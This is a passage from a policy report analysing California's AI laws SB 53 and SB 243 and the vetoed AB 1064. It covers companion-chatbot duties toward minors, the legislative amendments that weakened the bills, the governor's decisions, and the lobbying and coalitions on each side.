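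SB 243 is unclear about what happens when a protocol fails. SB 53 expressly requires large frontier developers to comply with their own frameworks, whereas SB 243 requires operators to "maintain" a protocol. An operator could argue that it did so even though its system missed one desperate message. An injured user, who has a right to sue, could reply that maintaining a protocol includes carrying it out. The user's argument seems stronger when failures are frequent than when a generally good system misses an ambiguous remark.

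The operator must also tell users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. This notice must appear in the app, browser or any other format people use to reach the chatbot. All users get the notice, including adults, and the law doesn't require it to explain why chatbots may be unsuitable.

### What operators owe users they know are minors

If an operator knows that a user is under 18, it has three more duties:

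1. It must tell the user that they are interacting with AI, whether or not anyone would be misled.
2. It must by default remind the user, at least every three hours of continuing interaction, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.
3. It must take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from generating sexually explicit images or video, or from telling the minor outright to do something sexually explicit.

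The rule on sexual content refers to "visual material", which does not include text, so a written sexual role-play could fall outside the rule if the chatbot never directly told the child to do anything. This gap is strange because the law grew out of the Setzer case, in which his mother's lawsuit alleged sexualised conversations with a text chatbot. Operators may still have duties under other laws, which SB 243 expressly leaves in place.

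All three duties apply only when an operator knows that a user is a minor. Until then, it owes the user only the general protections that apply to everyone. SB 243 does not require operators to ask for, estimate or check a user's age. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support for the bill partly because of this actual-knowledge standard, which it argued companies could easily ignore.

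This gives operators a bad incentive not to ask for users' birthdays. A company that asks acquires duties toward every child who answers honestly, and it can avoid those duties by not asking.

Suppose a user types "I'm in ninth grade and my mum took my phone". A person reading that would conclude that the user was about 14, but no employee may ever read it. It isn't clear whether the company knows the user's age because the message is on its servers, or because an automated system has labelled the account as probably belonging to a teenager. ZwillGen advises operators to plan for chats that clearly reveal a user's age. LegiList describes a version of SB 300, a follow-up bill by Padilla, that would replace "knows" with constructive knowledge, which generally means what a company should have known. That proposal suggests that Padilla did not think "knows" already covered this.

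AB 1043, signed on the same day as SB 243, will give many operators better information about users' ages. It requires apps to request a signal from the app store or operating system showing the user's age range. ZwillGen notes that the rule seems to cover only downloaded apps, so it might not apply when a child opens a chatbot in a browser.

These extra duties may soon lapse temporarily. The text of Adam's Law in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) deletes all three without setting a later date, so they appear to end on 1 January 2027, when new California laws normally take effect. Most of the stricter rules that replace them do not start until 1 July 2027.

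### The annual report

From 1 July 2027, each operator must report annually to the Office of Suicide Prevention, part of California's public health department. The report must give the number of crisis referral notices the operator issued in the previous calendar year. It must also describe the operator's protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal ideation by users, and for prohibiting the chatbot from responding "about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". That last phrase is probably not meant to prohibit every reply, since SB 243 itself requires a referral, but read literally it would cover even a kind and helpful one.

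The first reports should cover referrals made in 2026, so operators already need to be counting them. The Office will post data from the reports on its website.

The reports may not contain identifiers or personal information about users, and they may include only the information SB 243 lists. An operator therefore cannot use its report to disclose how many users it has, how many were children, how many people followed a referral, or how often its system missed someone in danger.

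Without those figures, the count will be hard to interpret. If one chatbot issues 200,000 referrals in a year and another issues 2,000, the first might have more users, more distressed users or a detector that flags harmless messages. The second might be safer, or it might be missing people in danger. Changes in one company's count over time may be a little more informative if its detector and number of users stay fairly stable.

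SB 243 also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". The law sets no separate start date for this requirement, so it seems to have applied since January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the law doesn't define "evidence-based" or "suicidal ideation", and that operators may have to analyse and store private conversations about mental health to detect risk. ZwillGen infers that a simple keyword filter would not be enough. The Office of Suicide Prevention is unlikely to settle these questions soon, because SB 243 gives it no power to write rules.

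### A four-hour conversation

Maya, an invented 15-year-old, opens a general assistant at seven in the evening for help with an essay and talks to it until eleven. At about half past nine she starts to describe how unhappy she is. If the assistant is a companion chatbot, the operator has these duties:

| Duty | Operator knows Maya is 15 | Operator does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain and publish a suicide and self-harm protocol | Yes | Yes |
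| Refer her to a crisis service if she expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Yes | Yes |
| Say that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Yes | Yes |
| Tell her that she is talking to AI | Yes | Only if a reasonable person would be misled |
| Remind her to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | Yes, by ten o'clock | No |
| Take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and direct sexual encouragement | Yes | No |

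Under SB 243, the operator's protocol must provide for a referral if Maya writes that she wants to die. This is the law's main protection against suicide, and it applies whether or not the operator knows her age. The law does not clearly require a referral if she writes only that she dreads school and has no friends, although a careful operator might offer one anyway.

Even if the operator knows that Maya is 15, SB 243 doesn't require it to contact her parents, have a person review the conversation or stop her if she keeps chatting until midnight. The law also leaves open whether a 20-minute dinner break would restart the three-hour clock.

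The company behind Maya's assistant might have to comply with both SB 243 and SB 53, since a companion chatbot can run on a frontier model. The two laws would require the company to look for different dangers and report to different state offices.

| | SB 53 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated party | Frontier developers, with fuller duties for large ones | Operators of companion chatbot platforms, whatever their size |
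| Trigger | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | Offering a companion chatbot to a user in California; knowing that a user is a minor for the extra duties |
| Kind of harm | Mainly catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Suicide and self-harm, mistaking a chatbot for a human, and minors' exposure to sexual content |
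| Who receives reports | Cal OES | Office of Suicide Prevention, from 1 July 2027 |
| What the public sees | Frontier AI frameworks and transparency reports, with permitted redactions; anonymised state summaries from 2027 | Notices in the product, details of the suicide and self-harm protocol, and data from the annual reports |

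## How were the two bills narrowed, and which stricter bill was vetoed?

SB 53 and SB 243 were both stronger in July 2025 than when they reached Newsom. Legislators removed independent audit requirements and much else from each. A third bill, AB 1064, kept a strict standard for children's chatbots, and Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed SB 243.

### SB 53 between July and September

Legislators expanded SB 53 before they narrowed it. In March 2025 it was still a whistleblower and public computing bill, which Bloomberg Law's *AI Whistleblower Measure Approved by California Senate Panel* (2025) described as a "slimmed down version" of SB 1047. Wiener's July rewrite added the transparency duties. A week later, with Wiener's agreement, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, added yearly audits and a requirement that companies report the first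 time a model crossed one of their own danger thresholds. The committee also lowered the number of deaths or serious injuries in the definition of catastrophic risk from more than 100 to more than 50.

The bill left the Assembly Appropriations Committee in weaker form on 29 August, and a second set of amendments weakened it further on 5 September. The table compares the bill after the July committee amendments with the final law.

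| | After the July amendments | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue that triggers the full duties | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Frontier developers with less revenue | No duties | Light duties |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Recipient of incident reports | Attorney General | Cal OES |
| Updates to the definitions | Attorney General, by regulation | Department of Technology, by advice to the Legislature |
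| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to Cal OES |
| Largest civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The higher revenue threshold probably changed little at first. The San Francisco Public Press counted only five Bay Area companies that the law would cover: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The threshold matters more for a future developer with, say, $300 million in revenue, which no longer has to publish a framework. Three trade groups complained that any test based on a company's size would miss small firms with dangerous models, and cited DeepSeek. The groups wanted the bill changed, but the governor's expert report had given the same warning. The final law partly addresses this by requiring even a startup like Cedar to report critical safety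 incidents. Under the July version, Cedar would have had no duties.

Losing the audit requirement was more serious. Each year, an independent auditor would have checked whether a company was following its own safety protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge. The company would have had to give the auditor all the information needed and send the Attorney General a summary. The July committee analysis compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. It also acknowledged that few qualified auditors existed, which is why the requirement would have started only in 2030. That delay answers much of the practical objection, so the case for dropping audits altogether looks weak. California took up the subject again in 2026.

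The civil penalties became simpler as well as smaller. The July version had three tiers, depending on whether the company knew about the violation and whether it endangered anyone. Companies would have had 30 days to correct the mildest violations. The final law sets a single maximum penalty, with the amount depending on severity. It gives companies no grace period to correct violations, though trade groups had asked for 60 days.

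Sending incident reports to Cal OES is defensible, since an emergency agency may respond faster than a prosecutor. The change to how the state updates the definitions is harder to defend. The earlier version would have let the Attorney General redefine a "large developer" by regulation from 2027 if, for example, dangerous models began to need less computing, whereas under the final law the Department of Technology can only advise. The Attorney General's power would have had limits, and extending the law to poorly funded developers would still have needed new legislation.

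Some smaller edits also weakened the final law. The July text required companies to describe their testing and mitigations "in specific detail", and removing those words made it easier to write a vague framework. The July text also covered a model's ability to "assist in a cyberattack", which would have included the closely supervised attacks that the final definition mostly leaves out. It covered harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident.

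### The whistleblower amendments

The July version of SB 53 protected every employee of a large developer, as well as outside firms that helped the developer manage catastrophic risk and those firms' staff. Between 2 and 5 September, according to the San Francisco Public Press, amendments limited the protection to employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that outside auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, had lost their protection. The expert report had recommended covering contractors and third parties.

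The test for a protected warning also became harder to meet. Under the July version of the bill, an employee needed reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a catastrophic risk. The final law requires reasonable cause to believe that they pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from such a risk.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the changes. He told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people qualified for the protections, more of them might use them unfairly against companies, and that the sponsors took the companies' worries about trade secrets seriously. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy, a transparency group, supported early drafts but criticised the result. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove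 how much damage a risk would cause.

Some of this criticism goes too far. A covered employee can report a danger before anyone is hurt, and can report a company for ignoring its framework even if no danger follows. The employee needs only reasonable cause and does not have to prove damage. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the law protects employees only after harm has occurred, except in the case of a predicted mass catastrophe. That claim rests on the definition of a critical safety incident, which helps determine who is covered but does not limit what they may report.

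The criticism about who qualifies for protection is much stronger. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the whistleblower rules as a way to enforce the law's transparency duties. They matter more now that the law requires no auditors, but an outside red-teamer who sees a company skip a promised test is in a far weaker position than under the July version. Even covered employees may find the law hard to use. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* warns that its many qualifications will make lawsuits long and expensive.

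### What SB 243 lost and gained

California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), a staff analysis of the July version, describes a bill that addressed both suicide and the ways companion chatbots keep people talking. Operators would have had to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or encouraging them to use it more. Some companion apps, for example, encourage more use by sending the message "I miss you" when a user goes quiet.

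Legislators removed this rule completely. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had argued that it restricted speech and would have to meet the strictest constitutional test. That was a real legal risk, at least for a ban that covered adults, but legislators could have kept the rule for children. SB 243 therefore requires operators to remind known minors to take a break every three hours, but operators may still design chatbots that make breaks difficult.

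The September amendments also removed the requirement that operators undergo independent audits and publish summaries of the results. The July bill exempted only customer service bots, as the Assembly privacy committee's July analysis shows. The final law also exempts several kinds of business software, limited video game characters and simple voice assistants. The July version would have required operators to give every user a notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. Under the final law, adults get a notice only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human.

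Annual reporting to the Office of Suicide Prevention now starts on 1 July 2027, a delay that was not in the July text. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project called this "an unacceptably long wait" (Wolffe, *Following teen suicides, companion chatbots will need to refer CA users*). The final law also drops the requirement that operators count how often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself. Operators must describe their protocols, but the only figure they must report is the number of crisis referrals. The count of how often chatbots raised suicide was probably the most useful figure in the bill, because it would have pointed to faults in the product rather than distress among its users.

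Some amendments strengthened SB 243. The July version had no rule on sexual content, and its suicide protocol dealt with what users said. The final law adds the limited sexual content rule for known minors and requires a protocol to prevent the chatbot itself from producing suicide content. Legislators also kept injured users' right to sue, although TechNet and other trade groups wanted only the Attorney General to enforce the law. According to a California Legislature analysis prepared for the final Senate vote, however, the amendments "significantly narrow" the bill.

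### The governor's part in the changes

Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, told the San Francisco Public Press that the late amendments to SB 53 resulted from discussions involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. His account is the best evidence that Newsom's office helped shape the bill. Anthropic provided technical assistance, and Wiener held talks with TechNet.

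This shows that the governor's office took part, but not what it asked for. The Legislature does not publish records of who proposes each edit. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details, and his staff would not say who asked for each change. The Senate Rules Committee gave the newspaper letters sent to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff.

The evidence is weaker for SB 243. Wolffe reports that critics believe legislators watered the bill down after input from industry, but that does not show that the governor's office was involved.

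### AB 1064, the stricter bill

AB 1064, also called the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act, was written by Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had added audits to SB 53. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, sponsored it. It would have prohibited operators from making a companion chatbot available to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of any of six behaviours. California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) lists them:

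1. encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating;
2. offering mental health therapy without direct professional supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help from a professional or suitable adult;
3. encouraging the child to harm others or break the law;
4. having erotic or sexually explicit interactions with the child;
5. putting validation of the child's beliefs or wishes above factual accuracy or the child's safety;
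6. putting engagement above the safeguards against the other five.

SB 243 requires operators to have specific procedures, whereas AB 1064 would have set a standard for the product itself. Suppose Maya, the invented 15-year-old, asks a companion chatbot how to lose weight quickly and gets dangerous advice. SB 243 has no rule on eating disorders. AB 1064 would have barred the operator from offering her the chatbot if the operator could have foreseen that it might encourage disordered eating.

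The two bills also treated age differently. At first, AB 1064 would have applied only to users the operator actually knew were children. From 2027, the operator would have had to treat every user as a child unless it had reasonably determined otherwise, so it could not have avoided its duties by not asking users' ages. The Attorney General could have sought $25,000 per violation, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

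The industry mainly objected that no general-purpose chatbot could meet the standard. A language model's answers vary, and a company that has tested its model thoroughly will know that it occasionally gives harmful ones. Read literally, "foreseeably capable" could cover a failure that happens once in a million conversations. A coalition of trade groups added that ordinary advice on healthy eating could count as encouragement to a user with an undisclosed eating disorder. In a letter asking Newsom for a veto, CCIA (2025), a computer and communications trade association, also argued that some children would pose as adults, and that developers would respond by imposing intrusive age checks or withholding their products from California.

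These are good objections to the wording, especially that of the fifth behaviour, which would have required companies to judge what is true as well as what is safe. They are weaker as evidence that teenagers would have lost access to AI. AB 1064 defined a companion chatbot more narrowly than SB 243 did, as one that simulates a sustained human relationship by remembering the user's information, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A company could have tried to avoid the definition by switching off memory and emotional questions for minors, while still offering them a chatbot for homework. It would have faced some legal uncertainty, because a model might ask an emotional question anyway, but a plainer product for teenagers was a realistic alternative to a ban.

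Newsom did not discuss that possibility in his veto message of 13 October. He called the harmful interactions "abhorrent" and supported the bill's goal, but wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He argued that adolescents needed to learn how AI works and how to judge its output, and that keeping it from them would not prepare them for the future. He promised to work with legislators the following year on another bill that would build on SB 243. Four days later, Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported that it was still unclear what changes would satisfy him.

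He also overstated SB 243's protections, writing that it requires operators to prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for younger users. Its rule protects only users the operator knows are minors, and it leaves out much written sexual content, which AB 1064 would have covered.

### Comparing the governor's four decisions

California's governor must explain a veto, but signing messages are optional. Micheli (2025), in *2025 Session Governor Bill Signing Messages*, notes that the state constitution specifies only veto messages. Signing messages are not binding, although agencies and the Legislature generally follow them.

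*Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) presented SB 53 as a balance between innovation and public safety, based on the expert report. Newsom asked the Legislature to align the law with any federal standards that were at least as protective. He did not repeat his objection that SB 1047 had chosen models by size. When he signed SB 243, his news release made a similar point, that California could lead in AI but had to do so responsibly.

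In his veto messages for SB 1047 and AB 1064, Newsom agreed with each bill's goal, objected to how far its restrictions reached, and promised another way to pursue it. He wrote that SB 1047 applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems, and later that AB 1064 imposed "such broad restrictions" on conversational AI.

| Bill | Kind of harm | Main demand on companies | Decision |
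|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Catastrophic | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Veto |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | Signature |
| AB 1064 | Present harm to children | Do not offer minors a chatbot foreseeably capable of listed harms | Veto |
| SB 243 | Present harm, especially to children | Maintain a suicide protocol; give notices | Signature |

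Newsom signed one bill and vetoed one bill for each kind of harm, so the kind of harm cannot explain the four decisions. Strictness fits all of them. Breadth, in the sense of how many people or products a bill covers, fits less well, because Newsom signed SB 243 even though it protects adults as well as children and defines companion chatbots more loosely than AB 1064. He also accepted a provision that companies disliked, since SB 243 lets users sue. Either of the vetoed bills could have kept a product off the market for being too dangerous, whereas the signed bills let a company offer almost any product if it follows the required procedures.

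Four decisions are a small sample, and lobbying would produce the same pattern if companies fight hardest against the strictest bills. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto of AB 1064 on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign", and Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* likewise described Newsom as largely siding with groups that had lobbied aggressively. Newsom may have believed his stated reasons, responded to the pressure, or both. His messages can't settle this, because a governor who gave in to lobbying would be unlikely to say so. His office's part in the SB 53 talks further complicates the test, since he may have made some choices before the bill reached his desk.

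### A weak law or no law

The best defence of the bills' authors is that they could not have won stricter laws. Wiener had already passed a strict bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 he repeatedly called SB 53 "light touch", and told a Republican legislator that a serious AI accident without any rules in place could provoke a reaction that really did stifle innovation. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another of the bill's sponsors, defended its transparency rules as "evidence-generating policy" that could help target later laws.

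Critics replied that a weak law can make people feel safer than they are. Rosenberg said that if SB 53 were the only AI safety law California signed, it would be "nowhere near good enough". The San Francisco Public Press warned that other states might copy its weaknesses. It cited a report that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had proposed replacing her state's stricter frontier AI bill with text almost word for word from SB 53, though the bill's sponsors resisted. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it might create a false sense of security, an objection that applies at least as well to SB 53, which requires no audits.

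Newsom's veto of AB 1064 supports the authors' defence, because he had a strict and a mild chatbot bill before him at the same time and signed only the mild one, SB 243. The veto also supports the critics, because he cited SB 243 in his veto message as a reason the state could do without AB 1064 for the moment. SB 243 served as a substitute for less than a year, until he signed Adam's Law in September 2026.

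The defence is weaker for individual cuts. Newsom could plausibly have vetoed a ban on releasing dangerous models. But there is no public evidence that he would have vetoed SB 53 for requiring companies to report stolen model weights, or SB 243 for requiring them to count how often a chatbot brought up suicide. Both duties would have supplied the kind of evidence he had asked for in 2024 without keeping a product from anyone.

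## Who supported and who opposed each bill?

SB 53 had 48 registered supporters going into its final votes, and SB 243 had three. That gap is a poor measure of the bills' popularity, since each then won 59 votes in the Assembly. SB 53 drew a broad coalition, while SB 243's list of supporters was short from the start and shrank in September, when several child-safety groups withdrew their support because they thought the bill had become too weak.

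Groups register their positions by writing to the Legislature, and staff list them in the analysis that members receive before a vote. The last lists are in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), which staff checked on 9 September, and the California Legislature's floor analysis of SB 243, which they checked on 10 September. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy is the only organisation listed as supporting both bills. The only ones listed as opposing both are the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA.

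### The coalition behind SB 53

AI safety organisations were the largest group among SB 53's supporters. They included Redwood Research, the Future of Life Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and two of the bill's three sponsors, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Other supporters included the California Federation of Labor Unions, the service workers' union SEIU California, a council of iron workers, the California Democratic Party and a few small technology companies.

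These groups supported the bill for different reasons. In *California Assembly Passes SB 53* (2025), the third sponsor, Economic Security California Action, praised the bill first for widening access to computing power and only then for its safety rules. The University of California had a direct interest because it was the preferred home for CalCompute. Unions have an obvious reason to like whistleblower protection. The long list of supporters is therefore weaker evidence of concern about catastrophic risk than it looks.

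Two child-safety groups, Common Sense Media and the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego, supported SB 53 even though it contains nothing specifically about children. These groups, at least, did not see a law on catastrophic risk as competing with their own cause.

The Secure AI Project made the main argument for SB 53 in a letter written with a coalition of advocacy groups. It matched the bill to four recommendations in the governor's expert report and told legislators that the requirements were "minimal" compared with what large companies already did voluntarily. That would reassure hesitant legislators, but it also implies that the bill would change little at first. The benefit would come later, if a company wanted to drop a promise, because the bill would prevent it from doing so quietly.

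The letter describes an older version of the bill, in which the Attorney General would receive incident reports and could redefine which developers the law covers. The Signals Network and Oakland Privacy are also still on the list, although both criticised how the amendments changed the whistleblower rules. Groups on the list supported SB 53 at some stage, but did not necessarily like the final text.

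### Why SB 243 had only three supporters

SB 243 had four registered supporters in spring 2025, eight in July and three in September. The three that remained were the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, the California State Association of Psychiatrists and the National AI Youth Council. Megan Garcia, the bill's best-known advocate, was never on the list because it covers organisations.

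Most of the losses followed the amendments of 4 September, which removed independent audits and many other provisions. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, reports from internal letters that Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project (the parent of Tech Oversight California) and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics revoked their support days before the final votes. Mothers Against Media Addiction also said that it no longer supported the bill, and blamed "dirty tricks" by the industry.

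The Tech Oversight Project complained that the amendments "set the lowest possible bar" for protecting minors and exempted video games and smart speakers. The pediatricians feared that the bill would give families a false sense of protection and that other states might copy it. They wrote that SB 243 risked becoming "an empty gesture" unless legislators restored protections such as the audits.

That goes too far, because the duty to refer suicidal users to a crisis service and an injured user's right to sue are real protections. The worry about false reassurance is more plausible, because a parent who hears that California has regulated companion chatbots is unlikely to learn that most of the protections for children apply only if the operator knows the child's age.

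The Transparency Coalition was on the list of supporters in July and absent in September, but it did not leave in protest. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla quoted the coalition's founders thanking him when the bill passed, and after the signing the coalition called the law "an important first step". The California Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry also dropped off the list, but that alone does not show that it had turned against the bill.

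One of the three remaining supporters, the California State Association of Psychiatrists, may have been backing an earlier version of the bill. In the letter that staff quoted, the association singled out a requirement that operators report how often they detected suicidal thoughts among minors. By then, the only count the bill required was the number of crisis referrals.

### The rival bill

The groups that withdrew their support for SB 243 had an alternative in AB 1064, which would have kept unsafe companion chatbots away from minors altogether. The Legislature was considering AB 1064 in the same weeks, and child-safety advocates largely supported it. On 10 September, the day the Assembly passed SB 243, Common Sense Media (2025) celebrated the Senate's vote for AB 1064 and described the bill as the only one in the country that protected children from AI companions while letting industry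 innovate. Its chief executive, Jim Steyer, later called AB 1064 "the bill that matters".

Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064, the stricter bill, which gave it a strategic reason to turn against SB 243. A governor who wanted to avoid AB 1064 could sign the milder SB 243 and say that he had acted, but this would be harder if no respected child-safety group supported SB 243. Newsom still signed SB 243 without these groups' support, and he cited it when he vetoed AB 1064.

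The strategy also had a disadvantage for adults, because SB 243's suicide protocol covers users of any age, while AB 1064 covered only minors. Legislators had reason to consider this, even if child-protection groups had little reason to do so.

Padilla and Bauer-Kahan supported each other's bills and said they would welcome Newsom signing both. Lima-Strong quotes Padilla as saying there was "no reason" the two bills could not "operate in harmony". Padilla said of the amendments that he would have liked the strongest possible protections but needed a legislature to pass his bill and a governor to sign it.

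Two people briefed on the matter told Lima-Strong that Padilla's side had consulted Newsom's office on those amendments, and Padilla said on the record that they had been working "very collaboratively" with the office. It is unclear what the office asked for, but the groups that withdrew were objecting to a compromise that the governor had probably helped shape.

### What the opponents argued

SB 53's eight registered opponents were all business groups. Three of them also opposed SB 243, and the others included the Business Software Alliance, the Consumer Technology Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. For the argument against the bill, staff quoted the Chamber of Progress, which is not on the list of registered opponents. It is a trade association funded by companies including Google, Apple and Amazon.

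The Chamber of Progress called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and warned that companies could face investigations over what a model might do instead of what it had done. It said that a threshold based on the cost of computing would catch harmless systems and miss small, dangerous ones. It also objected that publishing details of risks and safeguards could help competitors and attackers, and argued that the paperwork would divert startups' attention from "actual, demonstrable harms" to hypothetical ones.

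Some of this criticism was out of date, since the final bill had no test based on computing cost. The same objection applies nearly as well, though, to a threshold based on the amount of computing. The claim about startups is mostly wrong, because most startups have no duties under SB 53. The point about vagueness is stronger, since SB 53 never defines loss of control. The point about attackers is also stronger, though the law lets companies redact information that would endanger security.

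The Chamber of Progress's contrast between demonstrable and hypothetical harms would be more convincing if the group wanted strict rules for the demonstrable ones. But it opposed AB 1064, which dealt with harms that families had already described in court.

Trade groups criticized SB 243 mainly for its breadth and its enforcement. According to an early analysis by the California Legislature, a coalition including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce complained in the spring that general-purpose models would have to keep reminding users that they were not talking to a human. The final law partly addresses this complaint by requiring regular reminders only for known minors.

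The coalition also argued that private lawsuits would punish trivial errors, such as a glitch that delayed a three-hour notice, and that the Attorney General would enforce the law more consistently. In the California Legislature's July analysis, Assembly Judiciary Committee staff answered the first point by explaining that only a person who has suffered a concrete injury can sue, so a late notice that hurt nobody would not support a case.

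The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the only opponent of SB 243 that was not a business or legal-reform group, objected on free-speech grounds. It opposed the rule against addictive rewards, which legislators removed, and two provisions that remained in some form. It argued that the suicide protocol regulates speech by its content and is too vague about what an operator must do. It also argued that the notice that companion chatbots may not suit some minors wrongly assumes that all such chatbots are risky.

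Committee staff shared some of the constitutional concerns about SB 243. They thought the requirement to tell users that a chatbot is not human would probably survive a court challenge, because courts are fairly tolerant of rules that make companies disclose plain facts. They were more worried about the requirement to count conversations about suicide. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court had blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. Staff warned that a court might treat SB 243's counting requirement similarly, and noted that Padilla was willing to narrow it.

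This gives legislators a respectable reason, other than industry pressure, for dropping those counts. It does not explain why they dropped the audits, which staff did not single out as a free-speech problem.

### How some trade groups came round to SB 243

Several trade groups that had opposed both chatbot bills came to prefer SB 243. In a newspaper article that circulated in the Capitol before the votes, Adam Kovacevich, who heads the Chamber of Progress, called SB 243 "practical, targeted, and workable" and attacked AB 1064, claiming that almost any AI tool would fit its definition of a companion. Aodhan Downey of CCIA told Lima-Strong that SB 243 had become "more of a reasonable and tailored approach" than AB 1064. He thought AB 1064's ban on putting validation above accuracy would invite many lawsuits.

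Industry groups took different positions. TechNet conceded that SB 243 set clearer rules but still had "concerns with its approach". The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator, asked Newsom to veto both bills. It said SB 243 "opens the door to speculative lawsuits" that small companies could not easily absorb.

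| Group | SB 53 | SB 243 | AB 1064 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | Supported | Supported, then withdrew | Sponsored |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed | Registered as opposed | Opposed |
| TechNet | Opposed | Opposed; still had concerns after it passed | Opposed |
| CCIA | Opposed | Registered as opposed, but preferred it to AB 1064 | Opposed |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Praised the narrowed bill | Opposed |
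| American Innovators Network | Not on the final lists | Asked for a veto | Asked for a veto |

CCIA was still registered as opposing SB 243 on 10 September, so its more favorable comments two weeks later expressed a preference for SB 243 over AB 1064 rather than an endorsement. Once both bills had passed, the realistic way to stop AB 1064 was to persuade Newsom that he could protect children without it, and SB 243 was the obvious alternative. The trade groups may also have meant what they said, since the amendments to SB 243 had removed several of the duties they disliked most.

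No stricter alternative to SB 53 reached the governor that session, so its opponents had no worse bill to fear. That may be one reason the trade groups that warmed to SB 243 did not warm to SB 53 in the same way.

### The AI companies themselves

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz appear on none of the final lists, but they were not necessarily neutral. Anthropic had given Wiener's office technical help and publicly endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, yet it is missing from the list that staff checked the next day.

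The closest evidence of Andreessen Horowitz's position on SB 243 is the veto request from the coalition it led. Google helps fund the Chamber of Progress, which opposed SB 53 and preferred SB 243 to AB 1064. But a trade group represents many members, so its position can't be attributed to each company that funds it. Companies also sometimes let a trade group fight a bill that they don't want to be seen opposing.

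Nor did positions stay fixed. In 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 and backed Adam's Law, the stricter law on children's chatbots.

### Lobbying and advertising

Lima-Strong reviewed the groups' state lobbying disclosures for the first half of 2025 and the political advertisements on Facebook and Instagram.

| Group | Lobbying, January to June 2025 | Advertising |
|---|---|---|
| TechNet | Nearly $200,000 | About $10,000, against AB 1064 |
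| Chamber of Progress | Nearly $200,000 | None reported |
| CCIA | $60,000 | None reported |
| American Innovators Network | $40,000 | Over $50,000 in three months, on several California issues |
| Common Sense Media | Over $94,000 | None reported |
| Tech Oversight California | $1,500 | None reported |

The four industry groups together spent about five times as much on lobbying as the two advocacy groups. Both sides lobbied on many bills, so these totals don't show how much either side spent on SB 243 or AB 1064, and they are no guide to spending on SB 53.

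The advertisements are easier to connect to a bill. The American Innovators Network used more than two dozen of its 90-odd advertisements to attack AB 1064, warning that it would "hurt classrooms", and dozens more to attack another of Bauer-Kahan's AI bills. TechNet said in its advertisements that AB 1064 would leave teachers unable to prepare students for the future. Both groups presented a bill about companion chatbots as a threat to schools. This was a clever choice, because a parent who dislikes AI companions may still want a child to have an AI tutor. In his veto message, Newsom similarly appealed to what adolescents need to learn about AI.

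Common Sense Media later blamed the veto of AB 1064 on a multimillion-dollar campaign. Bauer-Kahan said she had never before seen an opponent hire new lobbyists at the last minute to fight her. The disclosed sums are far below millions of dollars, but they leave out the third quarter, when lobbying probably peaked, and anything companies spent directly. They are consistent with heavy pressure on the bill but don't establish how heavy it was.

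Advocates had other kinds of influence, but not enough to save AB 1064. In August, Jennifer Siebel Newsom, the governor's wife, spoke beside Bauer-Kahan at an event supporting child-safety measures, where she said that without regulation "we're going to lose more kids". In September, dozens of groups signed a letter urging Newsom to approve the bill.

### The roll calls

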